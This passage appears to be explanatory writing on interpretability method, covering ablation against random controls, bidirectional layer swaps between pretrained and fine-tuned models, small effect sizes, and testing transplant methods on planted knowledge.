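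Shih and colleagues selected four attention connections that seemed to update the hidden state in one version of their task. Disabling all four lowered their measure of the update by 0.53, while the median drop for 1,000 random sets of four, used as controls, was 0.055. The joint effect was also larger than the sum of the four separate effects, so testing the connections one at a time would have understated it. Random sets need checking too. In a first run by Gupta and colleagues, a programming error made six of eight random sets overlap the layers they were meant to be compared with.

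If researchers tune the main transplant, they should tune the controls just as carefully, or they risk the unfair comparison that Wang and Veitch found. They should also swap in both directions. *Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) does this at every depth of three speech models. One series of hybrids takes its first n layers from the pretrained model and the rest from the fine-tuned one, and the other does the reverse. When n reaches the total number of layers, each hybrid is one of the original models, which provides a built-in check.

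There must also be a clear difference to locate. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, swapping the first, middle or last layers of a 13-billion-parameter model changed its score on a broad knowledge test by −0.001, +0.003 and −0.002. Changes this small are weak evidence about any layer. Even a clear result for one task may not apply to another. *Represented but misread* traced the effect of post-training on recognising AI-written text to early layers, and its effect on judging negated statements to middle layers.

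Researchers could test a transplant method on planted knowledge before using it on a model where the knowledge's location is unknown. They could train only one module of a donor network on invented facts, then check whether the transplants identify that module. Repeating this with facts spread over two modules would show whether the method can recognise knowledge that has no single location.
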